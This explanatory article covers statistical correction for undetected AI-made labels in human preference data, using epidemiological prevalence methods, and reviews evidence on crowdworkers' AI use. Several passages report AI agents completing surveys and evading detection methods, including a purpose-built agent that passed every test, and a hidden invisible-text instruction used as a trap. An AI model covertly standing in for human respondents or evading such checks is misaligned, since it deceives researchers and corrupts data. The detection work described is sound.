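# Statistical correction for undetected machine-generated labels in human feedback data

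## Human feedback labels and what a correction should recover

Human feedback data record people's judgments of AI model output, and developers use them to train and compare models. In the most common task, a person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. Companies pay many people to do this work, and some of those workers let an AI model decide for them without telling anyone. The resulting data set mixes human and machine judgments without showing which are which. Statistical correction aims to estimate the share of these undetected machine-made labels and remove their effect on the results. Most of the methods come from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to estimate how many people have a disease using tests that are sometimes wrong.

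### How a preference label comes about

To produce a preference label, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, shown side by side, and either clicks on the better one or marks a point on a scale. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as examples a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers often reduce the scale to a choice between A and B before they train on it. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may be incorrect, because both answers can be wrong and the label then marks the less bad one.

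Developers commonly buy these labels from specialist vendors, which recruit and manage the annotators. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs around $500,000. The buyer writes detailed instructions with the vendor but mostly sees the finished labels rather than the annotators working.

One use of the labels is to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model, which learns from the labels to score any answer, and then adjusts a language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some newer methods train on the labels directly, without a reward model, and depend just as much on who made the labels.

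Developers also use preference labels for evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the votes feed a widely cited leaderboard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a log of about 1.8 million such votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The simplest summary of such an evaluation is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred model A to model B.

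### The target label

Contractors who train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do it, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One of them told Cox: "I just needed a little boost." Suppose that this contractor let a chatbot choose between two answers. To correct the label, one has to say what it should have been. "The better answer" will not do, because for many pairs no fact settles which answer is better. A more workable standard is the label that the assigned annotator would have given without AI help. This is the target label, and the notation is as follows:

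- Y* is the target label, with 1 for a preference for A and 0 for a preference for B.
- M is the label that the AI model gives to the same comparison.
- C is the provenance of the label, with 1 for machine-made and 0 for human.
- Y is the recorded label, the only one of the four that the owner of the data sees.

The four quantities fit together in one equation:

Y = (1 − C)Y* + CM

The equation reduces to Y* when C = 0 and to M when C = 1. The contamination rate, π, is the share of labels in the data set that have C = 1. For those labels, Y* is counterfactual because the annotator never formed the judgment, so no log or archive contains it.

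The definition does not require the human judgment to be right, careful or stable, and often it is none of these. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do the same. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that had not changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, although the choice between the stronger and the weaker model showed no trend in 2024. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that distressing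 work may push many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Such a shift would not average out as random noise does, but the hypothesis has not yet been tested.

At best, a correction for AI use recovers the data that the same annotators would have produced without AI, which would still have all of these faults.

### An invented data set

Suppose, as a running example, that we have 10,000 comparisons of models A and B. Annotators used an AI model for 30% of the labels, at random with respect to both the question and their own preference. People prefer A 52% of the time, and the AI model prefers it 64% of the time. A gap like this could arise if A is closely related to the chatbot the annotators used, since language models tend to favor their own answers over those of other models, a bias that Lambert also notes.

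The data owner also has a detector, which can be any procedure that flags labels or annotators as probably machine-made. It flags 60% of machine-made labels (a sensitivity of 0.60) and leaves 95% of human labels unflagged (a specificity of 0.95).

| Who made the label | Labels | Preferring A | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 7,000 | 3,640 | 350 | 6,650 |
| An AI model | 3,000 | 1,920 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
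| Total | 10,000 | 5,560 | 2,150 | 7,850 |

The owner sees only the bottom row, which shows a win rate of 55.6% and flags on 21.5% of the labels. A correction should recover a win rate of 52%, because annotators used AI at random and would have chosen A in 52% of the other 3,000 comparisons as well. The 3.6-point difference makes a near tie look like a clear lead. It is about seven times the standard error of a win rate from 10,000 comparisons, which is half a point. Collecting more labels in the same way would shrink the standard error but would not reduce the difference.

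### Two kinds of misclassification

The table contains two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. The first is about provenance: the detector flags 350 labels that people made and misses 1,200 that the AI model made, so it is wrong about C for 1,550 labels. The second is about Y*, since a recorded label can differ from the target label. A perfect detector would remove every provenance error, but we still wouldn't know what the annotators would have chosen in those 3,000 comparisons.

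Nor does a machine-made label have to be wrong. The chatbot will often pick the answer that the annotator would have picked. The error rate of the recorded labels is therefore not π but

P(Y ≠ Y*) = π × P(M ≠ Y* | C = 1),

the contamination rate times the chance that the machine label differs from the target label. The figures of 52% and 64% do not fix that chance. If the AI model agrees with people as closely as the two percentages allow, it differs from them on 12% of comparisons. If it agrees as little as they allow, it differs on 84%. With π at 30% in both cases, the error rate of the data could be as low as 3.6% or as high as 25.2%.

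The observed win rate is 55.6% at either extreme. A win rate is an average, so a comparison that the machine wrongly gives to A cancels one that it wrongly gives to B, and only the surplus shows:

observed win rate − target win rate = π × (machine win rate − human win rate),

where both rates on the right refer to the comparisons with machine-made labels. Here that is 0.30 × (0.64 − 0.52) = 0.036. The canceling is less help to a reward model, which learns from the particular answers that won and lost. Two data sets with the same π and the same win rate can thus do very different amounts of damage in training.

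When labels openly come from an AI model, their provenance is known and only errors about Y* remain. Researchers have studied this case at length. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labels can be more than 90% accurate and still bias an analyst's conclusions. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) treats a language model's verdicts like medical test results, with their own sensitivity and false positive rate. Secret AI use also makes C uncertain.

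### Counting cases without identifying them

Medical testing has an older and simpler version of this problem. In 2020 a survey tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. In a separate check, the test had given a positive result to 2 of 401 people known not to have the antibodies and to 178 of 197 people known to have them.

If 2 in 401 uninfected people test positive by mistake, the survey should contain about 16 false positives, which leaves about 34 real ones. The test also misses roughly one infected person in ten, so 34 real positives imply about 37 infected people, or 1.1% of the sample, compared with the raw 1.5%. Epidemiologists call the raw share the apparent prevalence and the corrected share the true prevalence. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, complain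 that many published studies report only the raw figure, which is biased.

The calculation cannot identify which 16 of the 50 positive results were false. A person with a positive result had about a two-in-three chance of having been infected, by the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, and no further arithmetic on the same test would improve on that. The total can still be estimated because it depends only on how often the test errs, which is far more predictable over thousands of people than any single result. Similarly, an owner who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can work back from 2,150 flags to 3,000 machine-made labels without knowing which 350 flags are mistakes.

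The correction fails if the test flags the sick and the healthy equally often, because the results then carry no information, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows. It also needs accurate error rates. The Santa Clara test's estimated false positive rate of 0.5% came from two false positives among 401 people, too few to rule out a rate of 1.5%. At that higher rate, the test could have produced all 50 positives in a county with no infections. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyzed the survey and judged it inconclusive about prevalence for this kind of reason. The test's sensitivity hardly mattered by comparison, since any value between 80% and 95% gave much the same answer.

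Detectors of AI use are at a disadvantage compared with antibody tests, because most were built to find patterns of wording in prose, and a choice between A and B has no wording. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to using text detectors on multiple-choice labels. In the invented data set, a single choice is only weak evidence of whether a machine made it. Before looking at a label, the owner would put the chance that it is machine-made at 30%. That chance rises to 35% if the label is A and falls to 24% if it is B.

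So the evidence has to come from around the label: pasted text, keystrokes, the time taken, the wording of any written comment, or how closely an annotator's choices over many items match a chatbot's. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work to use the text detector GPTZero or any similar tool, on the ground that these tools are unreliable, and instructs them instead to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Such methods should not be expected to have a sensitivity and specificity near 1, so the invented detector misses two in five machine-made labels.

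### What counts as AI use

The equation containing C describes full delegation, in which the annotator either pastes the question and both answers into a chatbot and records its choice, or starts a browser agent that does the whole job. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that read the instructions, click through the consent form and fill in the answers with almost no supervision.

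AI-assisted judgment fits less well. An annotator may read both answers, lean toward B, ask a chatbot and settle on A. Rilla and colleagues see a continuum from a little help to complete delegation, without clear cutoffs. Even openly shown suggestions can strongly influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, with five people per excerpt. A majority of the five chose 40% of the tags proposed by the language model GPT-4 when they worked without seeing them, and between 81% and 87% when the interface showed them. The assisted workers were no faster than the others, so a detector that flagged unusually fast work would have missed them. Tagging themes differs from choosing between two answers, and these workers had no reason to hide anything, but it would be surprising if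 the influence vanished in preference work.

The owner must decide which assisted labels count as C = 1. If only choices copied from a chatbot count, labels that a chatbot influenced less directly stay in the data as human judgments. If every label on which the annotator consulted a chatbot counts, M has to mean the label the annotator chose afterwards, and the owner can no longer reproduce M by running the chatbot on the same items. Either definition is defensible, but the detector and the estimate of π must use the same one.

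Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst output as sabotage. No AI model made those labels, so C is 0 and they are by definition target labels, even if they are worthless. Random clicks pull a win rate toward 50%, while the machine-made labels in the invented data pull it toward 64%, so a detector that really measures low effort will confuse two different distortions. The people who use a chatbot may also be the ones who would otherwise have clicked at random. In that case, the target labels that the machine-made ones replaced would favor A 50% of the time, not 52%. The invented example rules this out by assuming that AI use happened at random, which may not hold in real data.

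### When it matters who chose

Correcting for AI-generated labels may not be worthwhile. Some labels record a matter of fact, such as whether a calculation is right. If the AI model is right as often as the annotators, a buyer who wants only the truth loses little when annotators consult it. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI labels were more accurate or coherent than human ones. Developers already train openly on AI feedback. Lambert reports academic work in which AI-generated preference data performed about as well as human data, and recommends that teams new to the field try AI-generated data first.

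How far this argument applies depends on why the developer asked people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and a chatbot that guesses the designers' wishes well could replace them in this role. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what their community believes. Or they may have a kind of authority, like a small legislature, because they are a representative sample of the public. A chatbot can be good evidence about arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence about what a community finds offensive, because it does not belong to the community and can at most predict its views. However well it predicts them, it has no authority as a representative. In a study of public opinion or taste, then, a machine-made label means that the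 annotator's own answer is missing and something else has been recorded in its place.

Even for factual labels, accuracy is not quite enough. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-made data have low noise and high bias. Averaging over many people tends to cancel their independent mistakes, but annotators who consult the same chatbot repeat its mistakes, and averaging does not remove those. Evaluation can become circular when a model is scored against labels it influenced. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.47 against the tags of unassisted workers. The same model got 0.79 against the tags of workers who had seen its suggestions. Ignoring contamination is therefore justified only if the AI model annotators use is accurate and its errors differ from those of the models under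 test. A buyer who is content with machine labels can also produce them for much less than annotators charge.

A more awkward objection concerns the target label itself. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when researchers should stop treating AI help as contamination and accept it as part of how people normally respond. Researchers studying unaided human judgment should never accept it. A developer who wants to predict customers' choices may accept it if those customers will also be using a chatbot when they decide. Y* would then have to mean the label an annotator gives with the usual AI help, and some labels that now count toward π would no longer count.

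## How often annotators use AI, and how well that is known

In the invented data set, 30% of the labels are machine-generated. No published study has measured the share in real preference data. The available evidence is a news report about dismissed contractors and a larger body of research on people who take online surveys for money. The survey figures range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

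### Dismissals in AI training work

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for his September 2026 report on the news site 404 Media. Some of these projects employ more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which hires people to do AI training work. One contractor saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught."

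Other contractors catch AI use by looking for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. They must not tell a suspect what gave the AI use away, because that would make it easier to hide next time. They post doubtful examples on Slack and ask each other whether AI was involved. One contractor said, "Usually the answer is yes." Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs [large language models] to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

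Cox's report gives no rate of AI use, and a count of dismissals would not be enough to work one out. Suppose a project with 10,000 contractors dismissed 200 of them, all correctly. The share who used AI would be 2% if reviewers caught every user, but 20% if they caught one in ten. The Slack remark is also weak evidence, since people post only examples that already look suspicious. Most of the signs of AI use also concern written comments rather than choices.

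### Keystrokes and pasted text

Survey researchers can record what participants type and paste in the browser. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports three studies, run between May and July 2025, in which researchers logged the keystrokes of 928 people recruited through Prolific, a website where academics pay people to take part in research. The researchers flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% submitted text they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter this.

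With 928 people, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the 9% used AI, since pasted text can also come from a website or another person. The researchers therefore describe the answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding."

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a similar method on 250 people who answered questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using AI. The suspected rate was 8% in their basic five-minute survey on Prolific, 2% in a ten-minute version, and zero when they asked people to agree not to use AI. Each group had about 50 people, so the counts were four, one and zero, and the differences could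 easily be due to chance. Four in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 19%.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, Xu and Malkin flagged 41 of 49 people, or 84%. Ordinary participants taking shortcuts probably don't fully explain this, because 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses and none of the Prolific participants did. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the rival platform CloudResearch, offers a possible explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Between 2018 and 2023, his team investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data and found people, apparently in India, who often spoke little English and took surveys for the money. They would have an obvious reason to use a chatbot when a survey asks for written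 English.

Counting any copying or pasting gives a much higher number. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This figure is better read as an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word or move their own sentences around. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter test.

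The best-known estimate is now old. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts around June 1, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries were produced with AI help, and the confidence intervals around those two figures extend from 20% to 61%. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about a third. The later figure of 9% for survey answers on Prolific doesn't show that AI use there has fallen, because answering a survey is a very different task from summarizing an abstract.

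### Asking workers and researchers

Researchers can also ask people whether they use AI. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that about a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. That figure doesn't distinguish people who have done this once from people who do it every day. When Xu and Malkin asked whether people had used AI for the current survey, all 150 Prolific participants said no, including five whose copying and pasting showed that they had. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said yes, less than half the share that Xu and Malkin suspected of using it. People seem more willing to admit to using AI in general than to admit breaking the rules of a job they are about to be paid for, even when researchers promise, as Xu and Malkin did, that the answer will not affect their pay.

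For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers who buy crowd work, mostly specialists in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, often to evaluate model outputs, 44 said they had noticed AI use in their data.

The 44% is a share of researchers, and little can be inferred from it about the share of responses. If only 1% of responses came from AI, a researcher who collected 200 of them would have an 87% chance of receiving at least one. Many researchers may also have received such responses without noticing, which would make the 44% too low. The share reporting AI use was higher, at 60%, among researchers with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had collected more data or knew better what to look for. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge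 that people who consider AI use a problem were more likely to answer the survey.

Their evidence was mostly impressionistic. Of the 44 researchers, 28 cited an AI-like style and 28 cited unusually fast work, while only five had used an automated detector. Fast work is a doubtful sign of AI use, although OpenAI's contractors also rely on it. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance.

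### The dispute over AI agents

In all these studies a person was probably still at the keyboard. Researchers disagree about how often browser agents fill in whole surveys by themselves. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that such an agent can give coherent answers and evade nearly every existing detection method. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), it is "no longer tenable" to assume that a coherent response is a human one.

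Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that showing what agents can do does not show how many are doing it. They say Westwood conflates three behaviors: people getting a chatbot's help with their answers, an agent completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent operating inside a survey platform with no person involved. Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey. To earn money on a platform month after month, an agent would also need a credible account history and have to pass identity and device checks, which Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood never tested. Litman also considers this much harder than completing a survey.

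Each side also has some evidence about prevalence. Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI, and concluded that contamination was "real and substantial." Rothschild and colleagues reply that the audit was reported without the survey questions, the sampling plan or the analysis. They also think its rate is probably inflated, because there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick first took the usual precautions against AI use. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific and led by Andrew Gordon, who also co-wrote the reply, flagged fewer than 1% of responses from every provider except Mechanical Turk.

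Westwood declined to take part in that study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), he pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result and complained that outsiders cannot test the company's detection tool. Rothschild and colleagues similarly complain that Westwood has not released the agent's code. Publishing it would let others check the result but also help fraudsters.

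The financial interests are mostly on one side. Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, as the reply discloses. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits if people believe they are human. It also offers tools for detecting AI, which its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, described in an open letter about the dispute. Litman's company competes in the same market. Neither Rothschild and colleagues nor Retraction Watch reports any financial interest of Westwood's, though his reputation is now tied to the warning. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild and colleagues published it themselves.

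The best evidence on prevalence comes from university researchers outside the dispute. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that these people rarely failed and commercial agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% still failed at least one of the five. Online, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers. The Prolific figure is not significantly different from 2.4%, so the Prolific sample may include few agents or none.

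The same team had an expert design an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and it passed them all. But the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. So Westwood seems to be right about what agents can do, and Rothschild and colleagues seem to be right, for now, that few are on the better platforms. Cost is less of a deterrent in AI training work, where a single task can pay far more than a dollar.

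In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested from response times that bots had entered one of their Prolific data sets. After a critique, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, they accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that unusual timing could not establish this, though they still consider such studies vulnerable. The two sides disagree less than these titles suggest. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common kind of fraud probably still comes from people rushing to get paid. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

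### From survey answers to preference labels

| Source | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | A person submitted text without typing it | About 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | A person pasted in a suspicious pattern or admitted AI use | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Zulkey | A person says they have used AI on surveys | About a third of people |
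| Velutharambath and colleagues | A researcher has noticed AI use | 44% of researchers |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | A response failed a test for AI agents | 6% to 41% of responses |

π is a share of labels, and none of these results estimates it. Most of them count people, and one person may produce thousands of labels. If nine in 100 annotators use AI and each produces three times as many labels as a colleague who doesn't, 23% of the labels come from AI users. If those nine use AI only on hard comparisons, the share of machine-made labels could be well under 9%.

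Most of the figures also concern free text. A chatbot saves annotators the effort of writing, and pasting in its output leaves a trace. An annotator who only has to click A or B can cheat without AI by clicking at random. But choosing honestly between two long answers takes a lot of reading. A chatbot can do that reading, and the annotator then has no text to paste in.

People who use AI for written answers may still answer multiple-choice questions themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the other participants, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest, but they cannot confirm this. The difference may reflect the platform more than the use of AI, because 41 of the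 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the participants not suspected of using AI came from Prolific.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues came closest to observing people use AI to make a choice. One of their tests was a multiple-choice question that included an instruction to pick a particular unlikely answer, written in text invisible to people. On Prolific it caught seven of 200 participants whom the two strongest tests had missed, compared with one of the 211 people tested in person. But this was a single question in a survey, and the researchers warn that their tests may miss people who only consult a chatbot.

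Handing a choice to AI has also become easier since most of these data were collected. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of browser agents in the summer of 2025, before such products were widely available. In February 2026 they asked three agents to fill out the survey, using a plain request. Perplexity's agent completed the basic version in all ten attempts and Claude's in five, while Gemini's always refused. A trial registered in 2026, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, will examine how pay and bonuses affect AI use, but again among survey takers rather than annotators.

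In the invented data set, the effect of the machine-made labels on the win rate depends heavily on π. If π were 1% instead of 30%, with everything else unchanged, the labels would move the win rate by about 0.1 points, far less than the half-point standard error. At 9% they would move it by 1.1 points, and at 84% by 10. The owner of a given set of preference labels can't tell from the survey research which of these values is closest, so they have to estimate π from the data set itself.

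## Estimating the share of machine-made labels with an imperfect detector

The correction used for the Santa Clara antibody survey also works for a detector of machine-made labels. The algebra is short, but measuring the detector's error rates accurately enough is harder.

### From flags to a contamination rate

Let Se and Sp be the detector's sensitivity and specificity. If q is the share of all labels that it flags, then

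q = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the authors of a 1978 paper on screening tests. The numerator is the flagged share minus the share that the detector would flag if people had made every label. The denominator is Youden's J, the difference between the chance of a flag on a machine-made label and the chance of one on a human label. In the invented data set,

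(0.215 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.165 / 0.55 = 0.30.

The raw flagged share of 21.5% is too low here because the detector misses 1,200 machine-made labels and wrongly flags only 350 human ones. When contamination is rare, the raw share is too high. If only 1% of labels were machine-made, the same detector would still flag about 5.6% of the data set. Much more accurate tests have this problem too, as the Santa Clara survey showed. For the invented detector, the raw share is correct only when π is about 11%, because the misses and false alarms then cancel.

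*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that researchers can also apply the estimator separately to different groups. Suppose the detector flags 21.5% of one vendor's labels and 10.5% of another's. If its error rates are the same for both vendors, the false positive rate cancels when we subtract one result from the other, and the contamination rates differ by 0.11 / 0.55, or 20 percentage points. The dataset's owner can therefore be more confident about which vendor has the higher contamination rate than about either rate itself. If the detector's error rates differ between vendors, each vendor's estimate needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

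### Deleting the flagged labels

It is tempting to skip the algebra and delete every flagged label. In the invented data set, this removes 1,800 machine-made labels and 350 human ones. Of the 7,850 labels that remain, 1,200 are still machine-made, so contamination falls from 30% to about 15%. If the flags do not depend on which answer a label favors, the new win rate is

(6,650 × 0.52 + 1,200 × 0.64) / 7,850 = 53.8%.

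Deleting the flagged labels removes only about half of the error in the win rate, which should be 52%. The remaining error of 1.8 points is more than three times the standard error, so the near tie still looks like a real lead. At the same specificity, the detector would need a sensitivity of about 88% to bring the remaining contamination below 5%. Running the same detector again would not help, because it cannot distinguish the remaining machine-made labels from human ones.

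Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more machine-made labels but also delete more of the human labels that the owner paid for. Whatever the threshold, the number of flags is worth recording before the owner deletes any labels, because the estimate of π depends on it.

### How precise the estimate is

The example gives exactly 30% because its inputs are exact. In practice, an owner has to estimate Se and Sp from validation labels, whose origin is known. Suppose the owner's staff produced 200 labels with a chatbot, and annotators produced another 400 under supervision. With n labels in the data set, m known machine-made labels and r known human ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

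Var(π) = [q(1 − q)/n + π²Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J².

The three terms in the square brackets make very different contributions:

| Source of uncertainty | Labels | Term in brackets | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 10,000 | 0.000017 | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 200 | 0.000108 | 59% |
| Specificity | 400 | 0.000058 | 32% |

Dividing their sum by J² gives a variance of about 0.0006 and a standard error of 0.025, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 35%. The validation labels account for about nine tenths of the variance. Increasing the main data set from 10,000 labels to a million would reduce the standard error only from 2.5 percentage points to 2.3.

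The first term also assumes that the flags are independent, which is optimistic when one annotator produces thousands of labels in the same way. If the detector judges annotators rather than labels, n should be closer to the number of annotators. With 100 annotators doing equal work, the flagged share alone would contribute a standard error of 7.5 points.

Because the formula divides by J², a weak detector is very costly. Halving J while leaving the terms in brackets unchanged quadruples the variance. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, measured the sensitivity and specificity of several ways to detect AI agents in surveys, using people and five agents that each completed the survey 25 times. His results give a sense of how much J can vary:

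| Detector | Se | Sp | J | 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Visual illusions | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Invented detector | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Attention checks | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 31 |
| Questions people should be unable to answer | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 39 |

The visual illusions wrongly flag 29% of people, which is too many to justify dismissing an annotator based on the result. They would estimate the share of machine-made labels about as well as the hypothetical detector does when π is 30%. The attention checks seem safer because they wrongly flag only 14% of people, but with the same numbers of labels they would give a standard error of about nine percentage points.

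### When the validation labels are a random sample

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does not use the number of validation labels that are machine-made. That number has to be left out when the owner chose it, as with the 200 and 400 above. Sometimes an owner can instead establish the provenance of a random sample from the data set itself, and the machine-made share of that sample is then an estimate of π. With 600 such labels, this share would have a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

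Using the detector as well improves on the simple count. In the invented data set, the detector flags 21.5% of labels, and 84% of flagged labels and 15% of unflagged ones are machine-made. An owner could estimate those last two shares from the sample and apply them to the whole data set, which again gives about 0.30 (0.84 × 0.215 + 0.15 × 0.785). Statisticians call this the calibration estimator, and its standard error here would be about 1.5 points. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning*, cite a proof that it always has a smaller mean squared error than the Rogan-Gladen approach when the sample is random. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found a similar advantage for prediction-powered inference, which measures the average error in the random sample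 and subtracts it from the full-data result.

The calibration estimator is biased if contamination changes after the validation. Meertens and colleagues studied this problem for statistical agencies, which may check an algorithm once and then use it for months. Suppose π falls from 30% to 10% while the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The detector now flags 10.5% of labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator correctly gives 10%, but the calibration estimator gives 22% because it still uses the shares of 84% and 15% measured when π was 30%. Meertens and colleagues show that a larger validation sample does not remove this bias.

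When AI use is secret, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is often the only one available, because producing new labels of known origin is much easier than finding out who made a random sample of old ones.

### Impossible estimates and harmful corrections

The formula gives a negative contamination rate when the detector flags a smaller share of the data set than of the known human labels. If the true π is 1% and the owner has the same validation labels as before, the standard error is about two points, and roughly three estimates in ten would be negative. The formula can also give a rate above 100%, if the detector flags a larger share of the data set than of the known machine-made labels.

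Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated nearly a million data sets and got an impossible estimate in 4% of them, though that share depends on the scenarios they chose. They also cite an Australian study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only uncorrected figures. Correcting them would have given a negative prevalence in two age groups.

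The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, which is reasonable if sampling error can explain how far below zero it is. A result far below zero probably means that the specificity measured on the validation labels does not apply to the data set. For example, if the hypothetical detector flagged 5% of 400 known human labels but only 2% of the data set, the estimate would be −5.5%, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to leave the data uncorrected until someone has checked whether the error rates are relevant.

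They also tested confidence intervals and found that the traditional ones, including Rogan and Gladen's own, contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval performed well, as did one by Lang and Reiczigel that treats each validation set as if it contained one more correct result and one more error. This addition matters most when the validation set contains no errors, because the variance formula above would then treat the detector as perfect and add no uncertainty for it. A Bayesian estimate also always stays between 0 and 1, because it gives impossible values no probability. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) found that constraining the parameters considerably reduced the mean squared error with 50 validation cases but made no difference with 2,000.

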